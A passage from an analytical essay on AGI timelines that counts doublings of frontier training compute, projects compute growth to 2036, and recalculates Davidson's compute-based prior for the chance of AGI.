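The first 36 doublings took 54 years, and the next 22 took less than ten. Even within that decade, the compute record rose unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, it rose by only a third in the three years from September 2016, then about 35-fold in the eight months up to GPT-3.

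Some of these jumps may come from errors in the estimates. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP, for a ratio of nearly 500. The two figures for AlphaGo Zero are about eight doublings apart. If Lyzhov's figure is right, the record had nearly reached GPT-3's level by 2017, and the lull came after that. The number of doublings up to 2020 is the same either way.

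### From GPT-3 to the present

GPT-4 added 6.1 doublings to GPT-3's record. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, brought the gain since GPT-3 to 10.7 doublings and the count since 1956 to about 69. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the record doubled every 5.7 months on average. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. That is the top of the range of 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gave for 2010 to 2024.

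No public estimate puts a 2026 model above Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Epoch's data on closed models is thin after early 2025, so someone may have trained a larger model without it being listed. OpenAI chose not to break its own compute record with GPT-5, and other developers may have done the same, but they could have used far more compute than Grok 4 took.

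Three rough calculations all suggest that a run of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP was possible by late 2026. The first extends growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 to November. The second comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, which works out what OpenAI could train on the 400,000 to 500,000 chips due at its site in Abilene in 2026. The third uses Epoch AI's figure for the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, the whole site would perform

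1.5×10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.6×10⁶ ≈ 4×10²⁷ FLOP

A run of this size would use eight times as much compute as Grok 4's and add three doublings. The calculations show only what the hardware allows, and the owner of Colossus 2 rents part of it to Anthropic. The count to 2026 is therefore 69 on the published estimates and could be as high as about 72.

### How Davidson's forecasts have fared

Davidson made two forecasts for 2036. Both assume that the price of compute falls another hundredfold after 2020, which gives 6.6 doublings. They differ in how much the most expensive training run costs by then.

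| | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run by 2036 | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Doublings from spending | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Total doublings, 2020–2036 | 11.1 | about 21 |
| Largest run by 2036 | 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP | 6.5×10²⁹ FLOP |

The heading of his results for the high forecast also gives the spending as $100 million, but this is a misprint, since the results fit $100 billion. With his central inputs, the formula gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 for 21 further doublings (spending of $100 billion), close to the 13% under that heading, but only 7% for 11 doublings ($100 million).

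He called the low forecast conservative. Spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and at that pace it would have passed $100 million in about 2023. The high figure came from the upper end of a tentative forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. He thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investments had paid off by then. He gave the low forecast very slightly more weight.

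Davidson's low forecast failed within five years. Grok 4 came within half a doubling of the compute level it gave for 2036, and spending has already passed the 2036 figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, estimates that current frontier runs cost about $500 million in compute, five times Davidson's low figure.

The high forecast has been more accurate, but the record is well ahead of it too. Half of the forecast's 21 doublings had happened by July 2025, less than a third of the way through the period. If the record grows 5x a year from Grok 4, it will reach the high forecast's final level around the end of 2029. The early payoff that Davidson set as a condition has also arrived, at least in sales. Epoch AI reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to $30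 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Most of the error was in spending. A hundredfold fall in price over sixteen years means a dollar buys 33% more compute each year. Epoch AI measures an improvement of 49% a year in AI chips since 2023, which is faster by only about a sixth of a doubling a year.

### Physical limits to 2030

Training compute can't keep growing 5x a year until 2036, if only because of cost. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth Epoch measures. Bigger budgets therefore account for about three-quarters of recent doublings, whereas cheaper computing contributed more before 2020. If a training run costs $500 million now, ten more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise the cost to about $140 trillion, more than the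 whole world produces in a year.

Physical limits leave considerable room for growth before then. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. The constraints were electricity, chips, training data and latency. Latency is the delay that arises because some computations have to happen one after another, and it limits how much one run can do in a given time, however many chips it uses.

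| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Doublings beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | 4 to 9 |
| Power across several US sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 5 to 12 |
| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 8 to 13 |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 7 to 19 |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | 13 to 18 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 8.6 doublings beyond the compute used for Grok 4. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

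The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that used 4×10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster needing 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as power-efficient, a less precise number format would double the efficiency again, and training runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A single campus might supply 2 to 5 gigawatts. The best-supplied American company could probably draw about 8 gigawatts by spreading one run over several sites.

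Construction since then has been fast. Epoch AI reports on its trends page that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and it expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the record grows 5x a year, it would be about 2.8×10²⁸ FLOP by then. Hyperion would need about 290 days to perform a run that size at 30% of its 16-bit speed, or about half as long with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI expects developers to adopt. Hyperion alone could therefore keep the record on trend into 2028 if Meta used most of the site to train one model for many months.

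Longer runs can't supply much more growth after that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by about 2029, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2036. Developers have good reason to stop at a year, since a long run continues with old methods while better ones appear. Once runs stop getting longer, the record will grow by about half a doubling a year less than before, unless clusters grow faster to compensate.

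*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs will grow roughly another 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings, before they meet power and other limits, probably well within a decade. It cites Epoch AI's study, whose 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 is the baseline, more than four of the 13 doublings had already happened by Grok 4, and this estimate matches the previous one despite its larger figure. Growth of 10,000-fold from Grok 4 would lead to 5×10³⁰ FLOP, at the very top of Epoch AI's range for chips and beyond its range for power.

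### Money and lead times

Epoch AI's study left open whether anyone would pay for such runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the next generation of models will cost $1 billion to $10 billion and warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. If they do, training compute would grow much more slowly.

A slowdown could come even if revenue is good, because the leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's supply had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20% and both growth rates continue, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's supply. To keep it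 growing fourfold a year, capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from a base of around $1 trillion, already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The supply of chips is growing too slowly for them to avoid this choice. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

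Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next must wait longer each time. On recent trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but with these delays Epoch AI expects it around 2035. OpenAI's investment would then grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

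The lead-time estimate is rough. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase might add much less than a year to the lead time. The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of compute. Developers can make their largest training run grow faster than the stock by giving it a bigger share, and Epoch AI thought this could sustain growth of 5x a year for another year or two.

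OpenAI's plans point to a similar date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted the company's reported spending forecasts into FLOP. On these forecasts, OpenAI's compute for training and experiments stays close to the 2018–2025 trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assume that better algorithms also depend on compute, since researchers need it for experiments, so in their model halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Because of the slowdown, AI systems can first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. This result assumes that AI systems doing research can't make up for scarce compute.

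Earlier predictions of a slowdown are a reason for some caution about newer ones. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that growth in computing power would slow and that researchers would have to rely more on other approaches. They extrapolated from a doubling time of 3.4 months and thought a slowdown might have begun already. Growth has been slower than that, but the record still doubled about eight times between their report and Grok 4. The newer forecasts have firmer grounds, because in 2022 single runs cost little relative to what large companies could afford, and AI investment was nowhere near 1% of world output.

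### Three paths to 2036

Each path below starts from Grok 4, the last compute record with a published estimate, and runs to the end of 2036. The paths are scenarios based on the estimates above, with no probabilities assigned. Up to about three of the doublings in each path may already have happened in unreported training runs.

On the slow path, developers train a model with 4×10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, which their hardware allows. But revenue then disappoints, and nobody spends more on a single run for the next ten years. The price of compute falls only as fast as Davidson assumed, which adds about four doublings to the first three.

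The middle path reaches Epoch AI's 2×10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. This means compute grows about 3x a year on average after Grok 4, which is consistent with the recent trend continuing until about 2028 and then slowing markedly. If a run on Grok 4's scale costs $500 million and chips keep improving by 49% a year, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $22 billion. Budgets stay flat after 2030, and cheaper compute adds another 3.5 doublings by 2036.

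On the fast path, training compute keeps growing 5x a year until the spring of 2031, when the record run uses 10,000 times as much as Grok 4's. On the same assumptions, a run of that size costs about $500 billion. This path requires the economic acceleration that Epoch AI describes. It also requires more power than Epoch's 2024 study estimated would be available by 2030, although developers who plan three to five years ahead can have new power stations built. From 2031, budgets on this path stay flat.

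| Path | Doublings beyond Grok 4 by end of 2030 | Doublings beyond Grok 4 by end of 2036 | Doublings since 1956 | Largest run by 2036 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4.7 | 7.2 | 76.5 | 7×10²⁸ |
| Middle | 8.6 | 12.1 | 81.5 | 2×10³⁰ |
| Fast | 12.8 | 16.6 | 86.0 | 5×10³¹ |

The middle path is the most credible of the three. The slow path requires investment to stop growing almost immediately, but companies are already building much larger data centres. The fast path requires a single training run to cost half as much as the AI industry's capital spending in 2026. Even the middle path ends nearly two doublings above Davidson's high forecast, while the slow path ends about three below it.

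On all three paths, most of the doublings come before 2031. After that, budgets no longer grow and the record rises only as compute gets cheaper. On the middle path, the record then doubles about every 21 months, the same pace as before 2010.

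## Setting the chance that one doubling brings AGI

To turn a count of doublings into a probability, a forecaster also needs M, the number of doublings by which AGI was initially 50% likely. M is the weakest input to the compute prior. Estimates of past training runs supply n, and data on chips, power and budgets at least constrain d. But choosing M requires judging how often a doubling of compute delivers a new technology, and there is no reference class to base that judgment on. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies records how many years each one took, but nobody has a similar list in doublings of compute, because hardly any past technology came from running ever larger computations.

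He therefore estimates M indirectly, in two ways that he admits are speculative. The first converts the calendar-year prior into doublings of compute and gives an M of 91. The second starts from the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution and gives an M of 60 or 66.

### From years to researchers

The calendar-year prior gives AGI a 1/300 chance in the first year, and so a 50% chance within 299 years. Davidson assumes that this is right for a research field that grows at a typical rate. For the typical rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014 according to Bloom and colleagues (2017). If the number of researchers grows steadily, the total number of years they have worked grows at the same rate in the long run. In 299 years the total therefore goes through

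299 × log₂(1.043) = 18.2 doublings

An observer in 1956 would then give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 18.2 doublings of total researcher-years, and about a 5% chance within the first.

AI research has probably grown faster than 4.3% a year. Estimates in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21%. He prefers 11%, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the twenty years before 2019. At that rate, AI research doubled 9.6 times between 1956 and 2020 and will double another 2.4 times by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2.4/(18.2 + 9.6 + 2.4), or 8%, almost twice the 4.2% that comes from counting years.

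The typical growth rate is debatable too, because large fields dominate a national average and smaller ones may well grow faster. At 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields, 299 years contain 36 doublings instead of 18, and the 8% falls to 5%. This uncertainty affects every later figure in the chain, because M for compute is a multiple of the 18.2 doublings.

### From researchers to compute

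The multiple is X, the number of doublings of compute that are worth as much as one doubling of total researcher-years. Davidson's preferred value is 5, so

M = 18.2 × 5 ≈ 91

The first doubling of compute then has a 1/92 chance of bringing AGI, or 1.1%.

X has a precise meaning if the level of AI technology is A = RᵅCᵝ, where R is total researcher-years and C is the largest amount of compute used on one system. One doubling of R multiplies A by 2 to the power α, and X doublings of C multiply it by 2 to the power βX. These are equal when X = α/β. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the report gives the fraction as β/α, but the calculations use α/β.

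An X of 5 gives a doubling of research far more weight than a doubling of compute, but it is consistent with larger training runs driving progress because compute has grown so much faster. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, which is 18 doublings. At 11% a year, total researcher-years grew by 0.9 of a doubling over the same six years, which is worth 4.5 doublings of compute. Compute would therefore still account for four-fifths of the progress.

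The table gives Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036. In each cell, the first figure uses his low spending forecast ($100 million for the largest run) and the second uses his high one ($100 billion).

| Chance of AGI in the first calendar year | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16%, 26% | 14%, 23% | 11%, 20% |
| 1/100 | 15%, 25% | 11%, 20% | 8.7%, 15% |
| 1/300 | 13%, 22% | 7.0%, 13% | 4.4%, 8.1% |
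| 1/1000 | 8.6%, 15% | 3.0%, 5.5% | 1.6%, 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4%, 8.1% | 1.1%, 2.1% | 0.58%, 1.1% |

The formula d/(M + n + d) reproduces every cell to within a percentage point. In the 1/300 row, M is 18, 91 and 182. With 59 failed doublings (n) and 11 to come (d), the formula gives 12.6%, 6.9% and 4.4%. With 21 to come, it gives 21.5%, 12.3% and 8.1%.

X matters most to forecasters who began as sceptics. For someone who starts at 1/50, M is 3 to 30 doublings, so the 59 failures make up most of the denominator whatever X is. For someone who starts at 1/1000, M is 61 to 607, so the result depends mainly on X. With X at 1, even a forecaster who gave AGI a 1/3000 chance in the first year reaches 8% under the high spending forecast.

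### Where the figure of 5 comes from

Davidson bases X on a single result from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute developers needed in 2019 to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They counted the training operations each later network, mostly from open-source code, needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a popular image recognition test. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

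A 44-fold saving is 5.5 doublings. Total researcher-years doubled about once in those seven years if they grew 11% a year, so one doubling of research was worth about 5.5 doublings of compute. In general,

X = log(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of researcher-years)

The 44-fold saving is fairly reliable for ImageNet. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which lowers X only to 4.7. Other tasks give very different values of X. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, which makes X about 13.

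They also think 44 is probably too low. It covers only ways of matching AlexNet's performance using less compute, and leaves out advances that make something possible for the first time. They suggest those advances could add a further factor of 100 or more. Another factor of 100 over the same period would raise X to about 11. Davidson makes a similar point about his own estimate. He also concedes that the isolated observer shouldn't know about ImageNet results, and says he uses this one only as a loose guide.

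### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers have since measured the same kind of saving in language models, and most of their figures are higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares hundreds of models and estimates that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8x a year. With researcher-years growing 11% a year, that makes X about 10 and M about 181.

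Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, without assuming anything about how capability depends on compute. Their estimates of the gain in efficiency were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

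The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds savings of 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. These are savings in matching a capability that some model already has. That may be much easier than reaching the capability first, so these figures suit X less well than the others do.

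The table converts each rate into X and M. The row for 6x a year illustrates what "several-fold" would mean. The row for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the paper's own reconstruction of the gains from 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | X and M if researcher-years grow 11% a year | X and M if they grow 21% a year |
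|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | 5.2 and 94 | 2.8 and 52 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 7.1 and 129 | 3.9 and 71 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8x | 10 and 181 | 5.5 and 99 |
| Illustration | 6x | 17 and 312 | 9.4 and 171 |
| MIRI, low | 16x | 27 and 483 | 15 and 264 |
| MIRI, high | 60x | 39 and 712 | 21 and 390 |

Higher estimates of algorithmic progress therefore make AGI less likely in the compute prior. In the 11% column, under the low spending forecast, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 6.8% in the first row to 4.4% in the third and 1.4% in the last. Once X passes about 10.6, the chance drops below the 4.2% from counting years.

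This looks backwards, since better algorithms should bring AGI closer. It happens because the chain fixes the chance of AGI per doubling of research, so the more compute a doubling of research is worth, the smaller the chance for each doubling of compute. The compute prior doesn't include better algorithms as trials of their own. Hernandez and Brown describe a measure that would include them, "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency. They estimate that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, or 23 doublings, compared with 18 for compute alone. A forecaster who raises X because algorithms are improving quickly, but counts only raw compute, lowers the chance of AGI per doubling without counting the extra doublings that better algorithms provide.

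Faster growth in the number of researchers lowers X, because the same gain in efficiency then took more research. At 21% a year, the top of Davidson's range, the 2024 estimate gives an X of 5.5, close to the value he started with. For X to stay at 5, total researcher-years would have to grow 43% a year with efficiency gains of 6x a year, and 74% a year with gains of 16x. His 11% figure describes the two decades before 2019, so it is a poor guide to how many people worked on AI in 2024. The lower rows of the table pair it with an efficiency gain from 2023–2025, which probably overstates X.

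### Gains that need large runs

A deeper problem with X is that researchers and compute don't contribute separately. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed improvements such as newer activation functions or optimisers, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer design that most language models now use, together gave a gain of 7.9x. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to 76x.

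Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a higher one. They extrapolate that an early transformer recipe has a 352x advantage at 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88% of the total 3,360x gain, measured in doublings. This extrapolates far beyond their largest transformer, which had only 29 million parameters, and they warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they fitted for LSTMs. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also puts the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, and describes innovations that help little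 or even do harm without enough compute.

X therefore depends on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may be only about 20x, which makes X 2.6 if researcher-years grew 11% a year. At 1.3×10²² FLOP, the gain is 3,360x, which makes X 7.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that differ only in how much compute goes into training them. Compared with an LSTM, the models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year, which gives an X of 4.7, even though nobody in this example has invented anything since the first model. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, the gain stays constant and X is zero. X is calculated as if researchers were responsible for every gain in efficiency, including the part that comes from spending more on compute. Correcting for this lowers X and M, and raises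 the chance of AGI per doubling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual model, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, misspecified for this reason. It contrasts this model with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. In that case, no fixed number of compute doublings is equivalent to a doubling of research. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report had already raised this problem. If research and compute don't substitute for each other in the simple way that A = RᵅCᵝ implies, X depends on how much of each there already is, and its definition breaks down.

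Values of X from about 3 to 10 are defensible on this evidence, with M between 55 and 182. On the low spending forecast, the chance of AGI by 2036 then ranges from 8.9% to 4.4%. Davidson's value of 5 is well within this range of X, but newer data haven't narrowed the range.

### A lifetime and an evolution

The second method avoids X by setting the compute level at which AGI was initially 50% likely. Davidson considers two such levels and calls both highly speculative.

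One is the computation in a human brain from birth to the age of thirty, since a person becomes generally intelligent in that time. Joe Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, over about 10⁹ seconds, gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting from $1 of compute in 1956, M is

log₂(10²⁴ ÷ 6.5×10⁵) = 60 doublings

The other is the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, which Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Here Davidson uses the late start, brain debugging compute (10²¹ FLOP), so M, the distance from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹, is 66 doublings. He puts the chance of AGI by the time developers have matched the whole of evolution at 50%, though a reader might expect it to be much higher, because he wants a conservative hypothesis and because his framework doesn't work well with a level of compute by which AGI is almost certain.

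| Anchor | M | Failed doublings by 2020 | Low spending: Davidson, formula | High spending: Davidson, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 | 59 | 8.9%, 8.5% | 16%, 15% |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP | 66 | 8 | 13%, 13% | 22%, 22% |

The estimate based on evolution gives the higher chance of AGI by 2036, even though it puts the halfway point 17 orders of magnitude further away, because the count starts late and leaves out most of the doublings that failed to bring AGI.

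Davidson notes that both anchors give the first trial about 1.5 times the chance that the chain from calendar years gives it. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because much of it comes from how he pairs the anchors with starting points. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart and their starts are 15 apart, so M comes out similar, at 60 and 66. If the evolution anchor also had the $1 start, M would be 117, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6% on low spending and 11% on high, a little below the chain's results. He does have reasons for the pairing, including that the lifetime hypothesis allows AGI to need much less computing power than a brain, which evolution's later start would rule out.

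Errors in the brain estimate barely change the result. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith's median estimate, the lifetime M rises by 3.3 doublings and the 8.5% falls to 8.3%.

Training runs have since passed the lifetime level of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 was still 1.7 doublings short of it in 2020, PaLM exceeded it in 2022, and Grok 4 used 500 times that amount, all without producing AGI by Davidson's definition. This is unsurprising under the lifetime variant of the prior, which from the outset gave a 47% chance that all 69 doublings up to Grok 4 would fail. It would nearly refute the much stronger claim that AGI needs roughly a lifetime's compute, give or take a factor of ten.

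The failures lower the chance for each further doubling from 1.6% at the start to under 0.8% after Grok 4. The chain with M at 91 now gives 0.6%, so the two estimates have nearly converged. The lifetime variant's halfway point has also moved and is now another 130 doublings away, at about 10⁶⁶ FLOP. That is far beyond even the evolutionary level, and the human lifetime that originally justified the number now has little to do with the forecast.

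The fact that AGI has not arrived since 2020 counts slightly more against the evolutionary variant than against the lifetime variant. The evolutionary variant assigned a 12.5% chance in advance to AGI arriving during the 10.7 doublings between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compared with 8% for the lifetime variant, even though Grok 4 was still 14 orders of magnitude short of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

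## Why the probability falls in the 2020s and 2030s

Once M is set, the compute prior gives a chance of AGI for any single year. If the compute record has doubled n times without producing AGI, and doubles r more times during the year, the chance for that year is

r/(M + n + r) ≈ r/(M + n)

The approximation works because r is small compared with M + n. The calendar-year prior has the same form, except that each year is exactly one trial and M is 299. After t years without AGI, it assigns a probability of 1/(300 + t) to AGI arriving in the next year.

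The chain from calendar years sets M at 91, and Grok 4 brought n to 69. The record has lately doubled about 2.2 times a year, so the chance of AGI in a year at that pace is

2.2/(91 + 69 + 2.2) = 1.4%

For 2026 the calendar-year prior gives 1/369, or 0.27%, about a fifth as much. But if budgets stopped growing, the record would rise only as compute got cheaper, which Davidson assumed would add 33% a year. Then r would be about 0.4 and the chance of AGI would be 0.25% a year, slightly below the calendar-year prior. The two priors agree when the record grows about 35% a year.

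The yearly chance of AGI can fall because more doublings have failed to produce it or because compute doubles less often. At 2.2 doublings a year, failed doublings alone would take more than seventy years to halve the chance. A slowdown from 2.2 doublings a year to 0.4 cuts it by four-fifths at once.

### The yearly chance from 1956 to 2050

The table uses averages because the compute record rises in jumps, which can make figures for single years misleading. The formula gives a chance of about 0.3% for the three slow years from September 2016 combined and more than 3% for the eight months up to GPT-3, but it's implausible that AGI was really ten times as likely in the shorter period. From 2026 on, the table lists figures for the slow, middle and fast growth paths in that order, with flat budgets from the early 2030s to 2050. Each figure assumes that AGI hasn't arrived earlier.

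| Period | Doublings a year | Chance per year, compute prior | Chance per year, calendar-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2010 | 0.67 | 0.62% | 0.31% |
| 2011–2020 | 2.2 | 1.6% | 0.28% |
| 2021–2025 | 2.1 | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| 2026–2030 | 0.9, 1.7, 2.6 | 0.6%, 1.0%, 1.5% | 0.27% |
| 2031–2036 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.25%, 0.34%, 0.36% | 0.27% |
| 2037–2050 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.24%, 0.33%, 0.32% | 0.26% |

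(The fast path reaches 2.6 doublings a year in the late 2020s, more than the recent trend, because it has to make up for the months after Grok 4 in which no known run broke the record.)

The yearly chance of AGI was highest in the 2010s. The compute record has grown at almost the same pace since then, but more doublings have passed without AGI, so each new one has a lower chance of producing it. On the middle path, the yearly chance then falls by about two-thirds in the early 2030s, almost entirely because budgets stop growing.

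These yearly chances are high only compared with those of other years. On the middle path, the compute prior gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2050. The years up to 2030 stand out because so many doublings fall in them, but the prior puts most of its probability on amounts of compute that nobody will reach for a very long time, if at all.

### Where the gap between the two priors comes from

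With Davidson's central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% when trials were calendar years, and 7% or 12%, depending on the spending forecast, when they were defined by compute. Most of this gap predates the recent boom in training compute.

An M of 91 doublings matches an M of 299 years only if compute doubles 0.30 times a year, which means it grows 23% a year. Between 1956 and 2020, compute doubled 0.92 times a year on average, three times as fast. At that pace, 91 doublings take 99 years. With steady growth, the compute prior is therefore the same as a calendar-year prior with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/300.

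The table separates the effects, with M at 91 throughout.

| Growth of the record | Failed doublings by 2020 | Doublings, 2020–2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 doublings a year throughout | 19 | 4.9 | 4.2% |
| 0.92 doublings a year throughout | 59 | 14.7 | 9.0% |
| Actual record, then low forecast | 59 | 11.1 | 6.9% |
| Actual record, then high forecast | 59 | 21 | 12% |
| Actual record, then 0.30 a year | 59 | 4.9 | 3.1% |

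Steady growth at the average pace of 1956–2020 is enough to raise the chance from 4.2% to 9%. The low forecast assumes slower growth, at 0.69 doublings a year, and gives less than 9%. Only the high forecast assumes acceleration, to 1.3 doublings a year, which adds about three percentage points.

The last row shows that fast growth in the past doesn't by itself raise the probability of AGI. Past doublings count as failed trials, so they lower the chance of success from now on. If growth had dropped to 0.30 doublings a year after 2020, the compute prior would have given AGI a lower chance than the calendar-year prior does.

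The same fast growth made AGI before 2020 much more likely under the compute prior than under the calendar-year prior, at 39% compared with 18%. One of Davidson's tables indirectly confirms these numbers. He imagines a forecaster who starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible. By 2020, after years without AGI, this credence has risen to 23% if the trials are calendar years and to 29% if they are doublings of compute. Bayes' theorem gives these figures if the chances of AGI before 2020 were 18% and 39%.

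If compute grows at a constant rate, however fast, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is highest in 1957 and declines from then on. For the chance to peak in the 2020s and 2030s, either compute must grow faster in those decades than it did before and will afterwards, or the count of doublings must start late.

Starting the count later has a strong effect even if nothing else changes. With the $1 start, someone in 1956 who knew how compute would grow would have put 36% on AGI before 2016 and, on the middle path, 11% on AGI between 2016 and 2036. If the count starts at brain debugging compute, which the record passed around 2016, and M stays at 91, the probability is zero for the earlier period and 25% for the later one. The chance per year at the recent pace is then 2.0% instead of 1.4%.

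### Rerunning the prior from the end of 2026

If AGI by Davidson's definition hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calculation can be repeated from then. Some people would say it has. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, 2025, updated in October 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in July 2026, "We are, like, in the singularity now." In June 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said AGI was a few years away.

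Davidson defines AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and the evidence in Todd's article suggests that current systems don't meet this definition. In software tests by the evaluation organisation METR, the best models as of September 2026 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about three hours. They did worse on messy work without clear criteria for success, and most office jobs consist largely of projects that last weeks or longer.

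The table gives the chance of AGI on each path. The second column assumes that Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, and the third assumes that developers have already added three more doublings in unreported runs.

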